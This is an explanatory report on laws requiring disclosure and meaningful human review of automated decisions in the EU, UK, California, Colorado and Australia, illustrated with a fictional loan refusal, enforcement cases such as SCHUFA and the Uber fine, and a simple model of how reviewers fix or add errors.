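# Human review and disclosure of automated decisions as a shared service within an organisation

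## Automated decisions, human review and disclosure: what the law asks for

Banks, employers and public bodies use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. A growing number of laws require them to tell the people affected that software is making the decision, and many of those laws also let people ask for a human to review the outcome.

One fictional example illustrates most of the legal duties. Ruth Palmer, a self-employed electrician, applies on Calder Bank's website for a £9,000 loan to replace a van. The bank's software takes the figures from the form, adds a credit score from an outside bureau, and estimates the chance that Palmer will fail to repay. It rejects the application because that chance exceeds a limit the bank has set. This takes about two seconds, and no employee sees the application.

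The refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about someone made by software, or by a person who adds nothing of substance to the software's output. The second kind is common. If a clerk at Calder Bank clicked "confirm" under every refusal without opening the file, the refusals would still be automated. Palmer's refusal is also an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, withdraws or worsens something for the person affected.

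Software can apply a rule without making a decision about anyone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives two examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In the first, a shop chooses in advance which payment cards it takes, and the till accepts or rejects cards accordingly, so a human made the decision. In the second, a lettings platform uses a would-be tenant's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to allow or block the lease. The system makes this decision because it evaluates personal information. Calder Bank's software makes the same kind of evaluation.

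Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision before it takes effect, and Palmer's case had none. Human review is a person's reconsideration of a decision already made, at the request of the person affected; UK and EU law call it "human intervention". Disclosure is everything the organisation tells people about an automated decision, before or after it is made. For example, Calder Bank might put a pre-use notice on the application form stating that software will make or influence the decision. It might later send Palmer an outcome notice with the decision, the reasons for it and the ways to challenge it.

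### Involvement before, review after

In everyday speech, people use "review" for both human involvement before a decision takes effect and human reconsideration afterwards, and regulators do the same. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber for letting software suspend drivers' accounts. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The word "first" shows that she meant involvement before the suspension, which even a good appeals desk for suspended drivers would not have provided.

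In UK law, special duties apply to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO holds that this involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count, and spot checks are not enough because the unchecked cases get no involvement. One of the ICO's examples, close to Palmer's, is a bank whose software sets credit limits in real time and whose staff look at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as automated despite the complaints process.

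A bank can have a competent person with real discretion consider every case before the decision goes out, and then the ADM provisions don't apply, though ordinary data protection law still does. Or it can let the software decide and owe each applicant the safeguards, including human review. Suppose Calder Bank refuses 6,000 applications a month. If an underwriter spent ten minutes on each before the refusal went out, that would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. If the software decided instead, 3% of those applicants asked for a review, and each review took an hour, the bank would need 180 hours. These numbers are made up, but they show why an organisation that makes many decisions might accept the "automated" label and offer review afterwards.

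In some jurisdictions, rules on automated decisions can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer studies the score, weighs the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the refusal is a human decision under the UK and Californian rules. Colorado's new act can still apply to it, because the act covers software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone. Australia's new disclosure duty works in a similar way.

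### The main laws

| Regime | Trigger | Disclosure duty | Review duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Existence of the automated decision-making, meaningful information about its logic, and its likely consequences | Human review, a chance to give one's view and to contest the decision, where the decision rests on a contract or on consent | 25 May 2018 |
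| UK: UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the particular decision, on top of the general privacy notice | Human review, a chance to make representations and to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| California: rules on automated decisionmaking technology | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision, at businesses above a size threshold | Pre-use notice; on request, how the system produced its output and how the business used it | An opt-out from the software or an appeal to a human, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
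| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Software output that materially influences a consequential decision, even if a person decides | Notice at the point of interaction; plain-language description within 30 days of an adverse decision | Human review on request after an adverse decision; correction of wrong data | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia: Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | Program that makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, using personal information, where the decision could significantly affect someone | Entries in the privacy policy: kinds of information and kinds of decision | None | 10 December 2026 |
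| EU: AI Act, duties on users of high-risk systems | Use of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness | Telling people that they are subject to the system | None on request; trained people with authority must oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |

The European rule is the oldest. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive generalised the idea, which then became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 permits solely automated decisions with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Europe's data protection authorities read this as a prohibition with exceptions, so an organisation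 can break the rule even if nobody objects.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, named after a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under EU law, a bureau that supplied the score for a refusal like Palmer's could therefore have legal duties of its own.

The United Kingdom started from the same text but has reversed the rule. Since February 2026 an organisation may make significant decisions by software alone if it provides the safeguards. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the ICO's description of the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Two restrictions remain. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and an organisation cannot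 use "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal ground. Calder Bank no longer has to justify automating the decision under one of the old exceptions, such as necessity for the loan contract, which makes review more important.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two US state regimes, California's and Colorado's, which start on the same day and overlap only in part. California's rules bind only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, have personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The software must also substantially replace human judgement. The rules do not apply if a reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.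 Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. It covers software used to "make, guide or assist" a decision, so long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

California's and Colorado's rules both cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado's also cover insurance and essential government services. In California, a business must let people either opt out of automated decision-making beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt. In Colorado, people have a right of review only after an adverse decision.

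Colorado's enforcement provisions matter for anyone deciding how much to build by January. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years. The attorney general enforces the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation seems curable, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days' notice and a chance to fix it before starting an action.

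Australian law requires the least. Its duty concerns the privacy policy, a general document that few applicants open, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* confirms that the reform creates no general right to human review. But the duty is broad. It can cover spreadsheets with automated formulas, and software that recommends bonuses may remain in scope even if a manager approves them.

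The EU's AI Act regulates the system used to make a decision, whereas the GDPR regulates the decision itself. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. This is a duty of involvement, in the terms used above. The act gives no right to have a person reconsider the result, though Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. A European bank that scores loan applicants by software will therefore have to apply the AI Act to what happens before the decision and the GDPR to what happens after it.

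The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and Article 13, which governs what organisations must tell people when they collect data. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, so the sum may change.

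### What remains unsettled in December 2026

The UK articles are in force, but the official guidance on them is unfinished. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The regulator had changed its legal form on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It now publishes as the Information Commission's Office, still abbreviated to ICO.

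A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow the guidance and will matter more. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts must take the code into account and the regulator must have regard to it when enforcing the law. The regulations that require the code took effect on 12 May, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) then expected it before the end of the year. That now looks unlikely, because the regulator was still collecting evidence for it, on AI agents, until 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. In the meantime, Calder Bank has to work from the draft guidance, and details may change.

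Colorado's deadline is closer, and its requirements are in some ways less certain. The attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the first draft of the rules, dated 11 August, proposed standards for when software "materially influences" a decision, what people must be told after an adverse decision, and what "meaningful human review" requires. An organisation would want these points settled before it trains reviewers or writes letters. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

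In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the final rules would be issued only shortly before they took effect, and asked for at least twelve more months. The attorney general's office has instead said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw's objection that such a statement does not bind future enforcement is fair.

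*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended because the company xAI sued in April over the earlier Colorado law. That claim is a weak basis for planning, because the legislature has since repealed and replaced that law, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. California's position is firmer, since the state approved its rules in September 2025. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made them effective on 1 January 2026, with the duties on automated decisions following a year later.

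The EU is still deciding whether to change Article 22. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, included a rewrite that would have moved the article away from being read as a prohibition. A draft circulated among the member states in early 2026 removed those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the removal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position and will probably do so in February 2027, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*. The institutions will then negotiate, and the text can still change. The existing Article 22 applies in full until they finish.

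The AI Act's postponed deadlines, by contrast, have been in force since July. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

### How common automated decisions are, and what people think of them

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The figure was 10% among firms with 250 or more employees.

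Three quarters of UK financial firms used AI in 2024. Of their AI applications, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated applications were fully autonomous. In the public sector, a register of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public had more than 100 entries by November 2025. They include tools for scoring the risk of fraud in welfare claims and for choosing whom to investigate over tax.

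The 1% figure probably understates how many businesses owe the duties in the table. Legally, a decision counts as automated only if it lacks meaningful human involvement, and the ICO observes that many organisations therefore class their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers that the true figure is low because so many systems keep a person in the process, but this relies on the organisations' own descriptions. Among businesses that use AI of any kind, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, yet a survey answer cannot show whether the person checking would ever change a result. Where that person adds nothing, a "decision support" system is making automated decisions that the survey missed. The survey's question also does not match the Colorado or Australian triggers, since both cover software that merely assists.

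Evidence of public unease is much easier to find. The same assessment cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. In separate research for the ICO on recruitment, participants understood little about how automated decisions work and wanted clear information about when employers use them. Neither result shows how many people would ask for a review if they had the right to one, and Calder Bank would need that number to staff a review team.

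### Why build it once

Besides refusing loans, Calder Bank's software sets credit limits, freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud and sifts job applications, each of which can count as a significant decision in the ICO's view. A different business unit, meaning a part of the organisation that makes such decisions, runs each system. Without a shared service, each unit would write its own notices, train its own reviewers and track Colorado's rulemaking.

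Much of that work overlaps, because drafting Palmer's outcome notice, explaining the refusal and reconsidering it all require the same decision record: the inputs, the version of the system, the output, the reasons and anything a human did. A shared service, meaning one team and one set of systems that provide review and disclosure to all the business units, can keep these records in one form and use them to respond under whichever law applies. The bank then has one set of letters and procedures to change when the UK code or the Colorado rules become final. The drawback is that the shared team is further from the people who know the product, and whether the benefits outweigh this depends on how the bank divides the work.

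Palmer's refusal would pass through the parts of such a service in a fixed order. The bank's inventory of automated decisions is used to establish that the service covers her loan, and the software files a decision record. The service notifies her before the decision that software will make it, and afterwards of the result. An explanation component identifies which facts about her led to the refusal. If she objects, a review desk takes her request, passes it to a reviewer with the power to change the outcome, and sends her the answer. The last part is correction, in which the service looks for other applicants, including those who never complained, if the reviewer finds a fault that could have affected them.

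## What counts as meaningful human review

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer considers the case afresh and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. If Ruth Palmer asked Calder Bank to reconsider her loan refusal, an employee could open her file, see that the software had rejected her and confirm the rejection in under a minute. Palmer would be no better off, even though a person had looked at her case. Laws and regulators try to exclude this kind of review by setting out what the reviewer must know, see and be able to do.

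The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review in statute. The UK provision is much shorter. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires safeguards that "enable the data subject to obtain human intervention", and the detail is in the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do. Someone must review the decision and it must be possible to change it, but the ICO uses "should" for nearly everything about who the reviewer is and how they work.

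The Dutch and Californian texts start instead from the question of whether a person did enough before the decision for it to fall outside the rules on automated decisions. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is mainly about this, although the authority says its advice is also relevant to reviews on request. The authority published the final guidelines in July 2025, with the same themes of people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). California's three-part test covers interpreting the output, analysing it and having authority to change the decision.

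| Element | Colorado statute | ICO draft guidance | Dutch draft guidance | California's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Has the power to overrule the software, and feels free to use it | Can make or change the decision |
| Competence | Has training, and understands the output's purpose, limits and main factors | Has suitable training and qualifications | Has the skills to make the decision and a general grasp of the software | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
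| Evidence | "Relevant, available primary evidence" | The data and original facts the system used, plus anything the person sends | All relevant factors, including ones the software cannot process | The output and any other relevant information |
| Fresh consideration | "Does not default to the system output" | Cannot be "tokenistic" | Guards against automation bias and first impressions | Must analyse the output |
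| Time | No rule | No rule | Enough for the decision in question | No rule |
| Record | General compliance records for three years | How the person reviewed the decision | A written procedure, and reviewers who can justify their choice | No rule |

### Authority

An employee who can only send Palmer's file back to the lending department with a comment fails all four tests. Colorado's wording is "approve, modify, or override". The power to modify matters for loans because the right answer for Palmer might be £6,000 over a longer term. A reviewer whose screen offered only "confirm" and "reverse" couldn't make that change.

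Staff may also have the power to overrule the software but not use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022) on Polish job centres, where software sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system logged every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. These advisers had the formal authority that California asks for, but it made little difference to the people they profiled.

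The Dutch authority recommends that organisations not punish reviewers for mistakes but still check the quality of their work. It concedes that this monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software. It also warns about commercial pressure, giving the example of an insurance claims intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 that would require the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The other three texts contain no such rule. It would matter most where a person made the decision with the software's help, since a junior loan officer is unlikely to overturn a manager's refusal. Palmer's case had no human decision-maker, so Calder Bank could easily meet the rule. It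 would still be sensible to choose a reviewer whose bonus doesn't depend on the lending department's default rate.

### Competence

Under the Dutch draft, a reviewer needs to understand lending and have a general understanding of how the software arrives at its results. A reviewer who lacked that understanding of the software would have to redo the entire assessment to know how much weight its output deserves. The draft suggests testing this understanding by asking which inputs matter most, how the output changes if one of them changes, and how often the software is wrong. If nobody at Calder Bank can both answer these questions and assess a self-employed applicant's accounts, the authority suggests a team, such as an underwriter working with an analyst.

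Colorado's list is more specific. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. The act does not require access to source code or other trade secrets.

Training will not help a reviewer who sees only a number, which is a problem for organisations that buy their software. Colorado requires developers to give their customers instructions for meaningful human review, where applicable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) adds that these should include, as appropriate, instructions for finding the main factors behind a particular output. A developer that withholds a trade secret would still have to supply enough information in a form that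 protects it. A bank would be wise to settle in the purchase contract what information the developer will supply.

California sets requirements for what a reviewer must know but leaves training to the business. During the rulemaking, the California Privacy Protection Agency removed a requirement that businesses identify certain policies, procedures and training in their risk assessments, along with language about evaluating the need for human involvement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that a business "may consider" such measures. A Californian business could therefore meet the requirements with an experienced underwriter who had never taken a course, whereas Colorado's definition requires someone "trained to conduct the review".

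### Evidence

Software usually works from a simplified version of someone's circumstances, which causes many errors. The Dutch authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look suspiciously large. A person would recognise the typo at once, but only if they could see the original entry. In another of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. The software's data are correct but don't include the appointment.

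The ICO covers both situations. It expects reviewers to have "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used, and to consider any further evidence from the person affected. California also expects the reviewer to look beyond the system's output. Colorado's phrase, "relevant, available primary evidence", is harder to interpret because the act does not define it. For Palmer, the natural reading is that the reviewer should look at her bank statements and tax returns, if the bank has them, instead of the monthly income figure the software derived from them. "Available" suggests that the bank need not search for documents it never had. But it would be odd to treat a document as unavailable after Palmer had attached it to her request.

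A reviewer can ask for too much evidence. The Dutch draft notes that requests for extra documents can burden the person affected, and that data protection law limits what an organisation may collect. An underwriter who suspects that Palmer's income is seasonal could ask for one more year of accounts, but a request for her medical history would be harder to justify.

### Fresh consideration

Colorado's requirement that the reviewer "does not default to the system output" is the most direct wording of the four texts and the hardest to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the software reaches the same outcome whether or not they thought about the case. The requirement does not mean ignoring the software. California requires the reviewer to analyse the output, so a reviewer who refused to look at it would fail that state's test. The Dutch draft warns about people who distrust software even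 when it is more accurate than they are.

Organisations can control how the reviewer first sees the case. People tend to hold on to the first information they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If Palmer's file opens with a red "high risk" banner, the reviewer starts from that rating. The Dutch authority recommends neutral presentation and suggests having staff decide some cases before they see the software's answer. According to Seyfarth, Colorado's August draft would require the reviewer to be able to conduct the review without the software's help.

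Organisations often correct the data and run the application through the software again, which is useful but is not a human review. The ICO expects a person to assess any reconsidered decision before the organisation applies it. If Calder Bank corrected an error in Palmer's file, reran the model and sent out the second refusal automatically, both decisions would be automated and Palmer would not have had a human review.

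### Time and records

Only the Dutch draft treats time as a separate element. It sets no minimum, because a decision with smaller consequences may need less time, but it warns about daily targets. It cites Wagner (2019), who studied content moderators for a large social network. They typically had only a few seconds per item, and Wagner concluded that it was hard to call them decision-makers.

The other texts imply a minimum review time without stating one. If Calder Bank expected each reviewer to complete 30 reviews in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each review would get 15 minutes. In that time the reviewer would have to read Palmer's letter and accounts, examine what the software did, reach a view and write it down. Some cases are simple enough for this. But a reviewer who regularly ran out of time would have to skip the evidence or accept the output, and neither would meet Colorado's definition.

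The ICO says organisations should keep an account of how the person reviewed the decision. Colorado's act requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", but its examples, such as version numbers and changelogs, concern the software and not the reviewer's reasoning. An organisation that kept only those would struggle to prove that its reviewers did not default to the output. A few sentences on what the reviewer read, what they made of it and why they agreed or disagreed would be much better evidence than a log entry showing that someone closed the case.

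### California's appeal exception

Businesses must offer California's opt-out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal a decision to a human reviewer with authority to overturn it. The reviewer needs the same three abilities that determine whether a person was sufficiently involved in the original decision. The business must also explain how to appeal, keep the process easy and let people submit information for the reviewer to consider.

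For many businesses, an appeal will be cheaper to offer than an opt-out. Suppose 15,000 people applied to Calder Bank in a month, the software refused 6,000 and 2% of all applicants opted out beforehand. The bank would have to assess 300 applications by hand from start to finish, including many that the software would have approved. If 3% of those refused appealed instead, it would have 180 reviews, with much of the work already on file. These figures are invented, and a bank whose customers appealed often could find the opt-out cheaper.

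An appeal is often worth less to the person affected than an opt-out. Palmer can wait a few weeks for a new answer on a loan, but someone applying for a flat may win the appeal after the landlord has let the flat to someone else. An appeal also leaves the first decision to software, which some people object to on principle.

The exception makes the quality of review unusually important in California. If the reviewers cannot interpret the output or lack authority to change the decision, the business does not qualify for the exception. Unless another exception applies, it should have offered an opt-out to everyone who applied, including people who never appealed.

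### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit

After an adverse decision, Colorado's act gives people an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The UK and EU rights to human review have no equivalent limit. Colorado's limit appears only in the provision on review, so it does not apply to the separate right to instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data. That right does not extend to correcting opinions, predictions or scores.

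There is a reasonable case for the limit. The act can apply to an organisation with three employees, none of whom is independent of the others. Where software only assisted with a decision, a person may already have considered the case carefully. A full second review of every such decision could cost more than the decision is worth. Without some limit, organisations might stop offering small loans or cheap services to people whose cases are likely to be disputed.

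The case against the limit is that it rewards companies that automate everything and dismiss their experienced staff. Human review is then expensive for them, and they could use that expense as a reason not to provide it. The person affected cannot check the claim. The cost may also be smaller than it appears. At an assumed £40 an hour, 180 hours of review a month would cost Calder Bank £7,200, or £1.20 for each of its 6,000 refusals, which a large lender would struggle to call unreasonable.

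The August draft is an attempt to narrow the gap between these positions. Seyfarth reports that the draft lists factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and creates a presumption in favour of review for some adverse outcomes. Business groups and consumer groups have both asked for changes to the rules. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that several provisions in the October revision went beyond the statute or were unworkable in practice. But Crenshaw also named human review among the "highest-impact obligations", which should come first if the state staggers its deadlines. EPIC, a US privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules.

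Until the rules are final, the statute's structure offers some guidance. The cost limit applies to whether a person gets an opportunity for review, but the definition of meaningful review does not include one. On that reading, an organisation might justify declining to review a trivial decision, but it could not save money by using an untrained reviewer who sees only the score and still call the review meaningful. Colorado's courts have not yet ruled on this.

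### SCHUFA and the decision behind the decision

To judge a review, people first have to know which decision it should cover. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When she asked how the bureau had produced the score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

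The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument and treated the score itself as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it had not produced it.

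The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, but its judgment makes it risky to count on a final reviewer who nearly always follows the score. A European lender could give an underwriter full formal authority and still find that the bureau had made the real decision. Someone reviewing a refusal like Palmer's would then need to know what the score was based on, and perhaps to send part of the challenge to the bureau. UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

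### Amsterdam, 2023: proving that a person decided

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated and that people had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this claim in 2021, but the appeal court found that human involvement in the deactivations was little more than symbolic.

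The court reversed the earlier ruling largely because the burden was on Uber to show that its staff had done more than blindly follow the software, and it had not done so. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and it had not discussed the allegations with the drivers in person before acting.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a dispute about drivers' access to data. It treated some automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, so Ola had to explain them. The company's own description of its process did not settle the matter in either case. Both cases concerned human involvement before the decision, but an organisation defending its reviews would face much the same questions about who looked at the case, what they knew and what they did.

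### The 2026 fine against Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over a simpler failure. It found no human involvement in the deactivations it examined. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since ended the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

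Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine "disproportionate" and said that the company's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. Uber said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

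A dispute process comes too late to answer the main finding. Uber's statements about permanent deactivations are difficult to reconcile. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, from The Next Web, reports that Uber told DutchNews it "no longer" makes them through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, though the wording could be loose and the appeal may clarify it. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and the authority has not published a total for the automated suspensions.

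PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Uber is appealing this fine and is still contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. If the findings stand, Uber may also face claims from the drivers, because a Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action.

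### Recruitment

Recruitment is a harder test than Uber's deactivations because few employers would say that their hiring process involves no people. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and published the results alongside its draft guidance. Many of the employers described their tools as decision support. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that humans often had no meaningful involvement in practice, and that the tools were making decisions with significant effects on candidates. The ICO concluded that more employers may owe candidates the legal safeguards, including human review, than currently provide them.

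The employers took part voluntarily, so the study cannot show how common the problem is across the economy. Volunteers were probably more confident than average about their compliance. The problem probably arises when, for example, a tool ranks 800 applicants, a recruiter reads the top 40 carefully, and the company describes the result as a human decision. That description is accurate for the 40, but nobody looked at the other 760, so the ranking alone determined their outcome.

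The European Data Protection Board announced on 11 November 2026, in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, that EU regulators' joint enforcement action for 2027 will concern automated decisions in recruitment. It will focus on tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access to information. National authorities can choose whether to take part. An employer in a participating country should expect to be asked who considered the rejected candidates, and should be able to answer for a particular candidate as well as for the process in general.

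### A short test for a review process

Reading the review policy will not reveal much, since almost any policy promises a fair and thorough review. It is more useful to pick a closed case in which the reviewer upheld the software's decision, and put these questions to the reviewer with the file open:

1. Could you have changed this outcome yourself, including to something between yes and no? When did you last do so, and did it cause you any trouble?
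2. What were the main reasons for the software's output, and in what kinds of case does it tend to go wrong?
3. Which original documents did you read, and what did the person affected send in?
4. What did you think of the case apart from the software's answer?
5. How long did you spend on it, and what would have happened to your other work if you had needed twice as long?
6. Where did you write down your reasons, and could a colleague follow them without asking you?
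7. What evidence would have led you to decide differently?

A reviewer who cannot answer the last question probably did not review the case. If several reviewers struggle with the same question, the cause is more likely their training, screens or targets, and replacing the reviewers would not fix it.

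## How well human reviewers correct machine errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision but can also overturn a right one. A simple model shows when review reduces errors overall.

Suppose the software gets a share e of its decisions wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of those errors, and they wrongly change a share f of the correct decisions. Afterwards, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced:

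Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the software decides 5% of cases wrongly (e), and reviewers correct 40% of those errors (c) but overturn 2% of the correct decisions (f). In 1,000 cases the software makes 50 mistakes. The reviewers fix 20 of them and spoil 19 correct decisions, so the organisation has paid for 1,000 reviews and has one error fewer, a final error rate of 4.9%.

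Review helps only if the error rate afterwards is lower than e, which means e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f < e. Subtracting e(1 − c) from both sides and swapping them gives the condition:

e·c > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of cases in which reviewers fix an error, and the right side is the share in which they add one. When e is 5%, there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The table shows how the same reviewers, with c at 40% and f at 2%, would affect the results of better and worse software.

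| Software's error rate | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 40 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 25% | 100 | 15 | 16.5% |

Reviewers who improve on poor software can make good software's decisions worse, because the benefit of review depends on the error rate among the cases reviewed. Reviewing decisions on request can therefore work better than checking all of them, since people who have been wrongly refused have more reason to object.

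Suppose 300 of Calder Bank's 6,000 monthly refusals are wrong, and 180 people ask for a review, 45 of whom were wrongly refused. The error rate among the reviewed cases is then 25%. The reviewers would fix 18 wrong refusals and wrongly approve about three applicants, a decent result for 180 hours of work. But 282 of the 300 wrong refusals would stand, 255 of them because the applicants didn't ask for a review.

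The model gives every error the same weight, although a wrong refusal leaves Ruth Palmer without her van and a wrong approval could cost the bank £9,000. It also requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, so their results are clearer than anything a bank could learn from its own files, but the tasks are less like lending.

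### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, lowers c. Algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of software, raises f. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance".

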